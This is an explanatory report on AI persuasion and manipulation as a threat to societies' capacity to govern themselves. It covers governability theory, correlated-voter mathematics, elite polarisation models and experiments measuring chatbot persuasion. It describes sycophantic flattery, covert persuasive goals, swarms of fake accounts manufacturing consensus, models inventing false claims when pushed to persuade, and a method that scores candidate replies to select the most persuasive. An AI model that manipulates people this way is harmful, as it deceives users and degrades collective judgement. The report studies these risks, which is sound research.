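# Could AI-Enabled Manipulation Make Societies Harder to Govern?

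## What "harder to govern" means, and the steps of the argument

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write fluent text on almost any subject for very little money, and related systems can imitate voices and faces. Researchers have argued for several years about how this affects politics. Some think that persuasion and deception on this scale could not only mislead individual voters but also make a whole society less able to run its own affairs. Others reply that mass persuasion has always been hard, that radio and television raised similar fears, and that AI may inform people more than it misleads them.

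Both camps use their main terms loosely, which causes part of their disagreement. Here, "AI persuasion" means changing what people believe or do through text, speech or images that an AI system produces, whether by fair or unfair means. "Governability" and "manipulation" take longer to define.

### Three capacities

Governability is a society's capacity to form collective judgements, turn them into binding decisions, and have those decisions accepted and carried out. This is close to what *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) calls "collective self-determination". In that account, citizens form, contest and revise beliefs, institutions turn the resulting preferences into binding decisions, and officials then report back in a form that citizens can understand and challenge.

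Each capacity can fail independently of the others. In January 2024, days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, an estimated 25,000 voters received phone calls in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them to "save" their vote for November. This was an attack on judgement, because anyone who believed the call would wrongly think that voting in the primary meant giving up their vote in November.

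*The Crisis of Democracy* (Crozier, Huntington and Watanuki, 1975) gives Italy as an example of a failure to decide, because its weak bureaucracy and unstable political system could not take decisions at all. Britain in the same decade is an example of a failure of acceptance. Successive governments agreed pay limits with the trade unions to hold down inflation, but the agreements seldom lasted more than a year because the union federation was too weak to bind its own members (Schäfer, 2008, *Krisentheorien der Demokratie*).

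In *Ungovernability*, the sociologist Claus Offe describes a state that is chronically unable to make and enforce laws, provide basic services or resolve major conflicts. A single bad episode doesn't qualify. He admits that drawing the line between "adequate" and "inadequate" is partly a value judgement, though he thinks most people would recognise the clear cases.

Swinging an election is different from making a society harder to govern. Suppose manipulation tips a close vote, but the winner takes office and passes laws, and people obey them. The society has suffered one failure of judgement, perhaps a grave one, but it can still govern itself and can vote the winner out next time. A campaign that changes no result may still weaken acceptance by convincing the losing side that officials rigged the count.

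Polarisation is also different from poor governability. In *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues distinguish issue polarisation, where political views are far apart, from affective polarisation, where supporters of different parties dislike each other. Citizens who disagree fiercely can still vote, count the votes and comply with the law. Mutual dislike makes compliance harder, so it is a possible cause of poor governability. But less disagreement is not always better. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues worry about belief homogenisation, in which many people's views converge because they rely on the same few AI models. Such a public would score well on any index of polarisation while losing some of its ability to catch its own mistakes.

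The most damaging mistake is to confuse a society that governs itself well with one that is easy to rule. A government with good enough tools of manipulation might get a docile population, quick decisions and few objections. A ruler would call that country highly governable, but by the definition used here it has become less governable, because the judgements behind its decisions are no longer the public's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) names tyranny as one possible result of systematic political manipulation. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe a less obvious one, in which institutions keep functioning while their output drifts away from what the society wants.

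These discussions also often refer to democratic resilience, the ability of democratic institutions to absorb a shock or attack and keep working. Resilience is how much of a society's governability, meaning how well it runs itself at a given time, survives an attack. A country with little resilience could still govern itself well for decades if nobody attacked it.

### The ungovernability scare of the 1970s

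The worry is older than AI. *The Crisis of Democracy* was a report to the Trilateral Commission, which private citizens of Western Europe, Japan and North America had founded in 1973 to promote cooperation among their regions. It argued mainly that demands on democratic government were growing while the capacity to meet them stagnated. Crozier, who wrote the European chapter, called the political systems there "overloaded with participants and demands". He attributed this partly to an "information explosion" that had destroyed the distance governments had relied on keeping from the public. Huntington, who wrote about the United States, argued that during the 1960s newly active groups had pushed the state to do more while weakening its authority.

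Crozier's best evidence was a comparison of two decisions in Paris. In the 1890s the city argued openly, slowly and bitterly about its first underground railway, and arrived at a sound plan. In the 1960s officials settled on a regional express line in semi-secrecy, amid lobbying and bureaucratic infighting. They had better technical tools than the earlier planners but got markedly poorer economic and social returns. This is one case, and transport projects differ in many ways, but it suggests that a state can still make decisions after it has lost the ability to make them well.

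The forecast did not come true in the expected form. Three decades later, Schäfer found that the conservative theorists of the 1970s could not have imagined what followed: inflation almost vanished as a political problem, unions lost much of their influence, and parties won elections while promising welfare cuts. Governments recovered some room to act by leaving more to markets and attempting less. Public disenchantment with politics still grew, and Schäfer thinks this recovery contributed to it. The state's power to act grew while the public's faith in it fell, which is a good reason to measure the three capacities separately.

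Democracy Digest's *Ungovernability at root of the crisis of democracy?* quotes a later comparison from The Economist that raises another problem for the 1975 thesis. Governments mostly kept functioning through the strikes, riots and high inflation of the 1970s, but were stalemated in the later period, when the economy was calmer. This suggests that social turmoil and government paralysis need not go together.

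Offe draws two lessons that also apply to AI. First, he argues that ungovernability is a property of institutions, not of the events that expose it. When Hurricane Katrina hit New Orleans in 2005, the disaster came partly from the storm and partly from neglected levees and poor evacuation plans. Similarly, a flood of machine-written letters would do the most harm to an office that must read every letter but lacks the means to. Second, he argues that diagnosing ungovernability doesn't settle how to fix it. Faced with the same overload, conservatives wanted governments to promise less, and social democrats wanted to give them more resources. In Offe's reading, *The Crisis of Democracy* became a founding document of neo-conservatism. People who say that AI is making societies ungovernable may also already have a remedy in mind.

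### Persuasion and manipulation

In this report, manipulation means persuading people unfairly, by deceiving them or bypassing their judgement rather than giving them reasons they could endorse. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, makes a similar distinction. It describes rational persuasion as being open about its goals, offering relevant facts and sound reasons, and succeeding only if the evidence survives the listener's scrutiny. It describes manipulation as deliberately avoiding or weakening that scrutiny. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) adds that manipulation often hides the influencer's goals.

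Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups the proposed definitions into three rough families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Each misses something. For instance, nagging and guilt trips are neither hidden nor obviously deceptive, yet most people would call them manipulative. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of research on AI risks, calls the line between manipulation and legitimate influence contentious in practice. Three cases show where the line is clear and where it isn't.

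A chatbot could argue for a new airport using only correct figures and never mention the noise. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, choosing which facts to present can be enough to manipulate someone, but much depends on what the user knows. If the chatbot discloses that it works for the airport, it resembles a campaign leaflet, and a sensible reader will look for the other side. It is manipulating the user if it poses as a neutral adviser. Similarly, in one condition of the DeepMind study, Akbulut and colleagues gave the model a covert goal and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. That is hard to call rational persuasion by their own definition, because the person it was talking to did not know the goal.

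Posting a true statement about waiting times at a local hospital under the name of an invented nurse is manipulation. A fact-check would find nothing wrong, but readers are deceived about who is speaking. They give the statement more weight because they assume a nurse would know, and because they count her as one more independent voice. The manipulation gets worse as the number of invented nurses grows. A thousand of them produce a synthetic consensus, a false appearance that many independent people agree.

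The flattering assistant is the hardest of the three cases to classify. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after widespread complaints that the model had become too flattering and agreeable. Summerfield and colleagues trace this tendency, called sycophancy, to training in which people rate a model's replies and tend to reward those that echo their own opinions. Sycophancy can arise without anyone intending to influence users' politics, so some philosophers would not call it manipulation. Others don't require intent, or blame the designer for taking too little care over how the system influences people. The definition above is based on how the influence works, so flattery counts if it makes someone surer of a view without giving them any reason for it. Agreeing with a user because the user is right does not count, though the two can look identical from outside.

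The blurred line affects what the evidence can show, because most experiments record whether people changed their minds, not whether the means were fair. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome "persuasive efficacy" for this reason. They also found that how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how successful it was. A society could also become worse at governing itself without any manipulation. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues assume throughout that the AI systems do what their users want and respect human values, and they still expect harm from the sheer volume of use.

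### The argument in five links

Put together, the case that AI could make societies harder to govern has five links.

1. AI can change minds, or it can fake public voices, for example through AI swarms (groups of AI-run accounts that keep lasting identities, coordinate and adapt). Few on either side deny that it can do these things under test conditions, and the dispute is mostly about the size of the effects.
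2. It reaches many people. Sceptics press hardest here, because most people ignore most political messages, while the worried point to the chatbots that people already consult of their own accord.
3. The effects last, or small ones accumulate. Sceptics expect them to fade or to cancel out as rival campaigns adopt the same tools, and the worried expect daily contact with an assistant to add up.
4. The effects damage collective judgement or trust. Here the two sides disagree even about the direction, since sceptics think that AI could leave the public better informed.
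5. Institutions fail to adapt. Sceptics cite the printing press and the internet, to which societies did adjust, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues answer that AI leaves years for the adjustment where earlier technologies left decades.

An argument with five steps is weaker than it seems, because every step has to hold. If each step had a 70 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole argument would have about a 17 per cent chance (0.7 to the fifth power). At 90 per cent a step, it would have a 59 per cent chance. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how two people who differ modestly about each step can end up far apart on the conclusion.

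Fake public voices can also do harm without changing anyone's mind or reaching more than a handful of officials. After the 2020 US election, activists flooded local election offices with public records requests, and places such as Maricopa County in Arizona had to move staff from running elections to finding documents. The activists persuaded nobody and did not need AI. Harm of this kind depends heavily on the fifth link in the argument and hardly at all on the second.

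### What an experiment measures

Much of the evidence on the first link comes from randomised experiments, in which researchers assign people by chance to receive a persuasive message or to join a control group that doesn't receive it. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so the message probably caused any later difference between them. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine such studies of AI influence, with 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India. Participants first rated their belief on a scale from 0 to 100. They then talked with a model for at least five turns or, in the control group, turned over information cards, before giving their final view.

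Results are given in percentage points, so a move from 50 to 55 counts as five points rather than a rise of 10 per cent. If the chatbot group moved by eight points and the control group by three, the effect would be five. The effect also depends on what the control group does. The cards in the DeepMind studies also favoured one side, so the comparison measures what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. A comparison with people who had read nothing might well give a different figure.

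## Theories of how persuasive AI could damage collective decisions

An experiment of this sort measures how one conversation changes one person's opinion. The larger worry is the effect of years of conversations across a whole population, which nobody can test by experiment. Researchers have instead used informal arguments or mathematical models. They disagree about whether the danger comes from movements that want converts, companies whose assistants everyone consults, covert operators with many fake accounts, or governments that need a majority.

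### Persuasion and the shortage of time

In *Risks from AI persuasion*, the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes (2021) writes that political canvassing in the United States has small effects, if any, while friends and partners probably influence people's views a great deal. She thinks the difference is largely due to time, since a canvasser gets a few minutes with a stranger, while a spouse has years to learn what the other person cares about and can return to a subject whenever it comes up. No campaign can supply every voter with a charismatic, well-informed friend, but an AI companion or assistant could play that part for millions of people at once, and it wouldn't have to argue better than a human to have a large effect.

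She next considers ideologies, including religions. They already compete for followers, and those whose members try hardest to win converts and keep their children as followers tend to grow. But children drift away, converts learn only part of the doctrine, and false beliefs about the world are a handicap. A tutor or companion that repeated the doctrine accurately every day and answered each doubt as it arose would largely remove these obstacles. An idea's survival would then depend less on its truth and more on how aggressively its holders spread it.

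Parents who see other people's children adopting rival beliefs from an AI will want to protect their own children by letting them use only AIs that reflect the family's outlook. In the extreme case, Barnes expects either isolated ideological groups that can barely cooperate or authoritarian rule that never loosens because the state chooses what every assistant teaches. Large movements might gain most, since they have more money and conversation data to improve their tools, and a standardised AI teacher leaves little room for splinter groups.

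The damage these theories describe could happen gradually, because defences improve along with the tools of persuasion and the balance between them may shift only slowly. Even a slow shift would matter, because it would make a society slightly worse at noticing mistakes of every kind.

The premise about contact time looks more plausible than it did five years ago. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that over a billion people have taken up language models. But it also says the most common use is writing, editing and generating ideas, which is very different from daily instruction in a creed. The premise about fidelity looks weaker, because it assumes that each movement controls the AI its members talk to. If most people use the same few general-purpose assistants, the more likely danger is that everyone hears the same thing.

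Barnes raises the best objection to her own argument. Our ancestors gained both from manipulating others and from resisting manipulation, so natural selection should have left few easy ways to control a human mind. MKUltra, the CIA's Cold War research programme on mind control, had little success, and only about 5 per cent of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017. This is a strong argument that no short video could convert everyone who watches it, but it mostly applies to brief contact with strangers whom people have no reason to trust. The AI assistant she describes gives correct answers for months on matters that users can check, such as local news or which product to buy, and so earns their trust on matters they can't check.

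She also thinks training such a system seems feasible. For $100 million, a developer could buy 30 million ten-minute conversations by paying people $20 an hour to chat with a model and report their opinions afterwards. But the opinions people report straight after a chat may not be what they believe, or act on, a month later.

She attached probabilities to three kinds of system and called the numbers "very made-up". They were:

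- 15 per cent for a highly competent persuader. Half of the people who talked to it would come to trust it above all other sources for at least a few days, despite a warning that it might be lying.
- 30 per cent for a companion with about as much influence as a charismatic, opinionated partner.
- 30 per cent for an assistant that people trust more than their friends on questions they cannot check.

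Each figure is the chance that, with about $100 million of extra effort, the technology would become possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods. None of them is the chance that society would break down. She guessed that the overall danger from persuasion was "maybe 10x smaller" than that from standard alignment failure, in which AI systems seek power in pursuit of goals their makers did not intend. She also thought that most past alarms about a decline in public reasoning had been mistaken, so this one should be held to a higher standard.

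### Influence that nobody intends

*Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) also considers AI systems that change people's beliefs without anyone having planned it. In 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced that LaMDA, a conversational model he was testing, was sentient. Google did not want to persuade him of this, and his supervisor dismissed the idea.

Their larger argument is that if machines held most of a society's persuasive power, people's beliefs would track what the machines told them. Those beliefs would then depend either on the few people who run the systems or on whatever the training happened to reward. A company that trains a model to increase sales might end up with users whose beliefs make them more predictable and more profitable, even if no employee chose those beliefs. Competition offers only partial protection, because customers will drop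 an assistant for telling falsehoods only if they notice them.

Companies do train AI to hold people's attention. The makers of Xiaoice, a Chinese companion chatbot, built it to prolong conversations, and they report that a session averages 23 exchanges, against nine when two humans text each other. These figures don't show whether the chatbot changes what people believe. The worst case that Burtell and Woodside describe also depends on AI being extremely persuasive, for example more persuasive than 99 per cent of humans. They give several reasons why AI might fall short of that. It has no body and no first-hand experience, and many people distrust new technology and the companies behind it. People also tend to conform to those around them, and it is unclear whether anyone conforms to a single machine in a private chat.

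### Swarms and false agreement

Software can get round that last difficulty by imitating the group. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a malicious AI swarm by five properties: its accounts keep lasting identities, coordinate while varying their tone, adapt in real time, need little human supervision, and can operate on several platforms at once.

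Each property removes a weakness of older networks of fake accounts, which repeated scripted messages on a schedule. Investigators usually found those networks by looking for accounts that behaved too much alike to be independent. Accounts that write differently, post at different times and have a plausible past are much harder to pick out. Labour costs also limited how long older operations could run and how quickly they could change course, but a swarm needs hardly any human labour.

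Schroeder and colleagues emphasize synthetic consensus above other harms. People often judge a claim by how many others seem to believe it, and give more weight to agreement that crosses political lines. A swarm could plant the same view in many unconnected communities, and readers who believe the agreement is real may then spread the view in good faith.

They also warn of segmented realities, in which the accounts give each community its own misleading picture, in its own idiom, so that the groups no longer share enough facts to reach an agreement. This keeps the public from deciding at all, whereas synthetic consensus makes it appear to have decided something that it hasn't.

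People could also become less willing to accept collective decisions. A swarm of fake accounts might spread small, growing doubts about election commissions, courts or statistics offices until postponing a vote or rejecting a certified result seemed reasonable. An operator with this aim may not mind being exposed, because news that thousands of accounts were fake gives people a reason to doubt the real ones. The fake accounts could also harass politicians, journalists or academics until they left public life, before anyone realized the anger was artificial.

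Schroeder and colleagues call these pathways conditional. They acknowledge that Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, which they attribute partly to the limits of human labour. They also list trends that work against swarms: the public is growing more sceptical of unverified content, some users are moving to smaller communities, and others are returning to accountable news outlets. Platforms also have a reason to act, because they lose money if disgusted users leave. Schroeder and colleagues expect that platforms would keep manipulation at a tolerable level rather than eliminate it.

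These defences are real, but some of them also have drawbacks. People who retreat to private groups are harder for a swarm to reach, but they also meet fewer people who disagree with them. If everyone relies on verified accounts and famous names, ordinary citizens lose their audience along with the fake ones.

### How shared mistakes weaken a majority

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet gave a mathematical form to the idea that a crowd's wisdom depends on independent judgement. He considered a group that chooses between a right and a wrong answer by majority vote. He showed that if each voter is more likely than not to be right, and the voters err independently, the majority's chance of being right rises towards certainty as the group grows.

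If 1,001 voters each have a 55 per cent chance of being right, and they err independently, the majority will be right about 99.9 per cent of the time. Their individual mistakes largely cancel out, so their slight tendency to be right decides the vote.

Now let the mistakes overlap. Statisticians measure the overlap with a correlation, written ρ, which is 0 when one voter's error tells you nothing about another's and 1 when everybody is right or wrong together. A standard formula from survey sampling, which Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, apply to teams of AI agents, converts n correlated voters into an equivalent number of independent ones:

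n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 1,001 voters and a correlation of 0.1, the formula gives 1,001 divided by 101, or about ten independent voters. If we approximate the vote share with a normal distribution (a bell curve) that has the spread ten independent voters would produce, the majority is right roughly 62 per cent of the time. Adding voters would hardly help, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ, so even a million voters with the same correlation would be equivalent to only about ten independent ones.

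*Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) shows how much copying it takes to produce a given correlation between votes. In its model, each voter copies a single "opinion leader" with probability π and otherwise decides alone. If the leader is as accurate as the voters, the correlation equals π². A seemingly negligible correlation of 0.1 therefore means that each voter copies the leader about 32 per cent of the time, and a correlation of 0.01 means that each voter does so 10 per cent of the time.

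This model gives a bleaker result for the example than the bell curve does. If 32 per cent of voters copy the source, about 69 per cent of all voters get the answer right when the source is right, and only about 38 per cent do when it is wrong. The majority therefore follows the source, so 1,001 people are right 55 per cent of the time, no more often than any one of them alone.

| Correlation between voters | Equivalent independent voters | Majority right (normal approximation) | Majority right (all copy one equally accurate source) |
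|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,001 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 0.001 | about 500 | 99% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 91 | 83% | 72% |
| 0.1 | about 10 | 62% | 55% |

In this example, a large enough electorate can outvote its source when the source is wrong, but only if the rate of copying is below about 9 per cent. Above that rate, adding voters makes no difference.

The result also depends on how accurate the source is. If it were right 90 per cent of the time, voters who copied it 32 per cent of the time would produce a correct majority about 90 per cent of the time, which is worse than the ideal independent crowd but far better than 62 per cent. So a shared AI adviser could improve collective judgement if it leads people towards well-founded expert views, but its remaining mistakes would be nearly impossible to outvote. The theorem also covers only questions that have a right answer, such as whether a dam will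 hold. How much a town should spend on parks is mostly a matter of what its residents want.

### Voters were never independent

One objection is that voters have never been independent in the way Condorcet's theorem assumes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a secret ballot stops voters from influencing each other's votes but doesn't make their errors independent. Voters have read the same reports, speak the same language and share the same assumptions, so a misleading report misleads many of them at once.

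Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, argues that competence and independence are hardly ever plausible together, and that which one is plausible depends on which trials we count. Suppose a convincing liar testifies at a trial. Across all trials, jurors may well be right more often than not, but their errors are correlated because they hear the same witnesses. If we count only trials with this particular witness, the shared cause is fixed and the jurors' remaining errors may be independent, but most of the jurors are now wrong. AI therefore could not take the 99.9 per cent figure away from a real electorate, because the electorate never had it.

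The harm depends on how much AI adds to the correlation that already exists, and added correlation does less damage when there is already some. In the normal approximation, raising the correlation from zero to 0.01 lowers the majority's accuracy by about 17 percentage points, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.15 lowers accuracy by only about two. People who already get their news from a few broadcasters are less independent to begin with, so added correlation from AI should reduce their collective accuracy less.

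Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept that voters were always correlated, but reply that assistants differ from broadcasters in two ways. People watch the news and then do something else, whereas an assistant can be involved in work, personal decisions and casual conversation all day. Broadcasts are also public, so a rival outlet can point out an error, while a chatbot's slant shows up only in millions of private conversations. The privacy point seems stronger. It suggests that a shared error would last longer before anyone caught it, though it doesn't imply that the correlation is higher.

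They also explain why assistants would make people's views more alike. The same training on human ratings that encourages flattery also favours safe, uncontroversial replies, which narrows the range of ideas a model expresses. Users who want to save effort tend to accept the framing a model gives them. Since a few companies supply most of the models, many people start from the same framing.

Evidence supports parts of this chain. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* reports randomised trials in which models made people's writing more alike and influenced the views they expressed. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) cites a rise of nearly 70 per cent in essays that stayed neutral on contested questions after prolonged use of a model. However, these findings concern what people write with a model's help, not how they vote, and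 a writer may leave a bland paragraph in place without having changed their mind.

Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied entries to programming contests on the website Kaggle as AI assistants spread. The code became more alike in its wording, but he found no sign that contestants' approaches to the problems had converged. The result may not carry over to citizens forming a view on pensions, who mostly lack the strong reason contestants have to think differently from their rivals. Even so, it means that similar prose is weak evidence of similar thinking.

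The answers of AI models can be extremely correlated. When Bertalanič and Fortuna gave hard multiple-choice questions to copies of one small model, the copies agreed almost completely before any debate, and thirty copies debating produced no more variety than one. Longer debates did not help. Of the changes they tested, only mixing models from different developers raised variety above this limit. If the same holds for people who take advice from AI, the number of different models in use matters more than the number of people using them.

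Assistants could also have the opposite effect and reinforce what each user already believes. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call this belief reinforcement and think it could coexist with homogenisation, since a model may be moderate by default and still side with a user who has strong views. Reinforcement might harm the accuracy of majority decisions less than homogenisation would, because scattered errors still offset one another. But it would make each error harder to correct through argument, which the public needs to fix mistakes that voting alone can't.

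### Why a ruler might want a divided public

The theories so far treat division as damage. Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, asks when people in power would choose to divide the public. In his model, an elite chooses between two policies and needs the support of at least half the public to carry one out. The policy it prefers may change as circumstances change. It can shift public opinion, but the resources this takes rise steeply with the share of people it has to move.

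Suppose, for example, that an elite gains 1 in each of two periods if it gets the policy it wants, and that moving a share x of the public costs it 10x². Now 70 per cent of the public supports the elite's preferred policy, but there is an even chance that the elite will want the opposite policy in the second period. If it does nothing now, a reversal would require moving 20 per cent of the public at a cost of 0.4, so its expected cost is 0.2. If it instead spends about 0.04 now to lower support to about 63 per cent, its expected cost later falls to about 0.09. The total is about 0.13, so the elite saves by weakening its own majority.

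A nearly even split in public opinion gives an elite a kind of insurance, because a small push can tip the majority either way. Kunievsky proves that an elite without rivals never moves opinion further from an even split, and that it moves opinion towards one faster when persuasion is cheaper. If persuasion in the example cost ten times as much, moving 20 per cent of the public would cost 4, far more than any policy is worth, so the elite would leave the 70 per cent majority alone. High costs used to protect the public from this kind of steering, and AI may lower them.

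The result changes if a rival elite with opposite aims takes power in the second period and has the same tools. The rival can tip an evenly divided public just as easily, so the first elite does better to build a majority so large that overturning it would cost the rival more than the policy is worth. Kunievsky calls such positions "semi-lock" regions. In the example, this takes about 82 per cent support. Raising support to that level from 70 per cent costs only about 0.14, for an even chance of keeping a policy worth 1. The elite therefore unites the public, which it would have divided if it had ruled alone.

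Rivalry tends to dampen division only while persuasion is fairly expensive. As persuasion gets cheaper, the majority needed to deter the rival grows, and once the cost in the example falls below 4x², even a unanimous public is worth overturning. In simulations over a long horizon, Kunievsky finds that low costs lead to an evenly split public even with two rivals, because neither can deter the other and each wants opinion to stay easy to shift.

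Polarisation in this model means only that the public splits evenly on a yes-or-no question. People in the two halves need not dislike each other or hold extreme views. The divided country is also easy to rule, though an elite shapes its public opinion. The model leaves out the costs of real division, such as violence and lost cooperation, and it assumes that the elite can buy changes of opinion at a known price.

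### Whether rival persuaders cancel out

Many sceptics answer all of these theories by arguing that every side will have persuasive AI. If two campaigns push equally hard in opposite directions, opinion should end up roughly where it began.

The jury example supports this reply, because it shows that competition between persuaders can restore much of the independence that a single persuader destroys. Suppose again that voters copy someone else 32 per cent of the time, but that half of the copying now follows a source that is right and half follows one that is wrong. The copied votes roughly cancel out, the remaining voters decide the outcome, and the majority of 1,001 is right about 98 per cent of the time. The majority is still more likely to be right than wrong as long as the correct source gets more than about 40 per cent of the copying.

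But opposing campaigns can offset each other only if they are roughly evenly matched. Burtell and Woodside expect persuasive power to shift towards those with money, personal data and AI expertise, and towards those whom regulation doesn't bind. Schroeder and colleagues give two reasons why well-meaning AI swarms couldn't offset malicious ones. Platforms often reward outrage and fear with more attention than civil argument gets, and groups that care about honesty can't impersonate people or exploit their biases. Two large parties in a national election may be evenly matched, but a village probably can't match a mining company that wants to dig a pit next to it.

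In Kunievsky's model, two rival elites face the same costs of persuasion, but public opinion can still end up either more united or more evenly split than it was. The model is only a partial test of the sceptics' claim that rival campaigns offset each other, because the elites take turns in power and only the one in office persuades. Campaigns that compete for the same voters at the same time might offset each other better.

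The argument that opposing AI campaigns cancel out is a good reply to fears about who wins elections, but it does little to answer fears about trust and overload. Perfectly matched campaigns cancel out only each other's effect on the direction of opinion. Two AI swarms arguing over a school closure, for example, may leave the balance of views unchanged but bury posts from local parents. Readers who find out may then distrust all the comments, including the real ones. An agency that must answer every letter also gets twice as much mail when both sides automate instead of one.

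### Possible harms of unknown size

Theoretical models can show that a harm is possible and under what conditions. A shared adviser makes majority decisions less reliable if people copy it often, if it is no more accurate than they are and if no rival adviser offsets its influence. Cheap persuasion makes a divided public more likely when one elite rules alone, or when persuasion becomes so cheap that rival elites can no longer deter each other. The models also show that the same technology could do good under other conditions.

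All of these theories depend on numbers that have to come from observation. In the jury example, the majority is right 99 per cent of the time or 55 per cent, depending on the correlation used. Kunievsky's model assumes a cost of changing minds, and if AI persuaded hardly anyone, that cost would be so high that the elites in the model would do nothing. The case for worry therefore depends first on how much a conversation with a machine changes people's views.

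## Laboratory experiments on how far AI changes minds and actions

In recent experiments, talking with a persuasive chatbot for about ten minutes has typically moved people's views on ordinary policy questions by around ten points on a 100-point scale. The effect is smaller for views of well-known politicians, and most of it fades within months.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports the largest of these experiments and was published in *Science* in December 2025. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The team collected about 77,000 responses from adults in Britain, using 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with statements about an issue, talked with a model instructed to argue for a particular position,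 and then rated the statements again. The control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants could leave after two turns without losing pay, but they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes on average.

A 200-word text by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people by 2.9 points more.

### What makes a model more persuasive

Larger models were modestly more persuasive, with each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model adding about 1.6 points. The further training that turns a raw model into a product could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size, released less than eight months apart, differed by 3.5 points, slightly more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

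Size had mattered even less in an earlier experiment on single written messages. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) showed 25,982 people messages from 24 models on ten US political issues. The largest models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. That advantage disappeared when the researchers controlled for whether messages were coherent and on topic, which the best models' messages already always were.

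In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to persuade. They used 56,283 conversations to build a second model that predicted how much each possible reply would change a person's mind. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This method, a small version of the scheme that Barnes costed at $100 million, added 2.3 points to the 7.3 that openly available models achieved without it. It raised one model small enough to run on a laptop from about six points to nine, level with a version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points. The method therefore narrows the gap between well-funded and poor persuaders, and a group that uses it on its own copy of a model doesn't have to get past a company's safeguards.

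Personal information about participants made the model only slightly more persuasive. The researchers gave the model a participant's initial opinion and reasons, and also trained it on data that included age, gender, party and other details. On average this added 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5, and no version added more than one point. This is good evidence against the fear that a campaign with a database of voters could find the right argument to persuade each one. But the researchers didn't test the kind of companion or assistant that Barnes described, which would know a user from years of conversation rather than a short questionnaire.

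The choice of strategy made more difference. Telling models to concentrate on facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for telling them only to be as persuasive as they could. Some techniques with a good reputation among campaigners did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive, including moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic questions and personal stories.

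The researchers estimate that an actor who combined the most effective model, instructions and training could shift people's views by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among those who disagreed at the start.

### Why accuracy falls as persuasion rises

The best predictor of a model's persuasiveness was the number of checkable claims it made. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The researchers checked 466,769 claims with an AI system whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers, and found 81 per cent accurate.

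The most persuasive settings were less accurate than that. The newer GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 per cent of the time when told to concentrate on facts, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. It was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than the older, less persuasive version. In the most persuasive combinations, conversations contained an average of 22.5 claims, 30 per cent of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16 per cent across all conditions. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

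However, the falsehoods don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author of the study, told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). He suspects that a model pushed to produce more and more facts runs out of true ones and starts inventing them, according to *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026). The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy may also be avoidable. Training a model to imitate successful conversations made its claims about five points more accurate without making it less persuasive.

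False claims matter more when the position they support is also false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. Models that were allowed to lie substantially raised belief as well as lowering it. Participants rated the model that promoted the conspiracy as more informative than the one that debunked it. Telling models to give only accurate information made them much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to take part.

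The two studies are probably consistent. Someone arguing for or against higher fuel duty has plenty of true facts to draw on and gains little by inventing more, but far fewer true facts support a conspiracy theory. Requiring models to be accurate would therefore do a good deal to stop them from spreading fictions, but much less to limit one-sided argument about policy.

### Candidates in three national elections

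Voters tend to hold firmer views about a presidential candidate than about fuel duty. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether AI could change even these firmer views in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature* on the same day as the *Science* paper. About two months before the 2024 US election, 2,306 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and it had instructions to be respectful and factual (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025).

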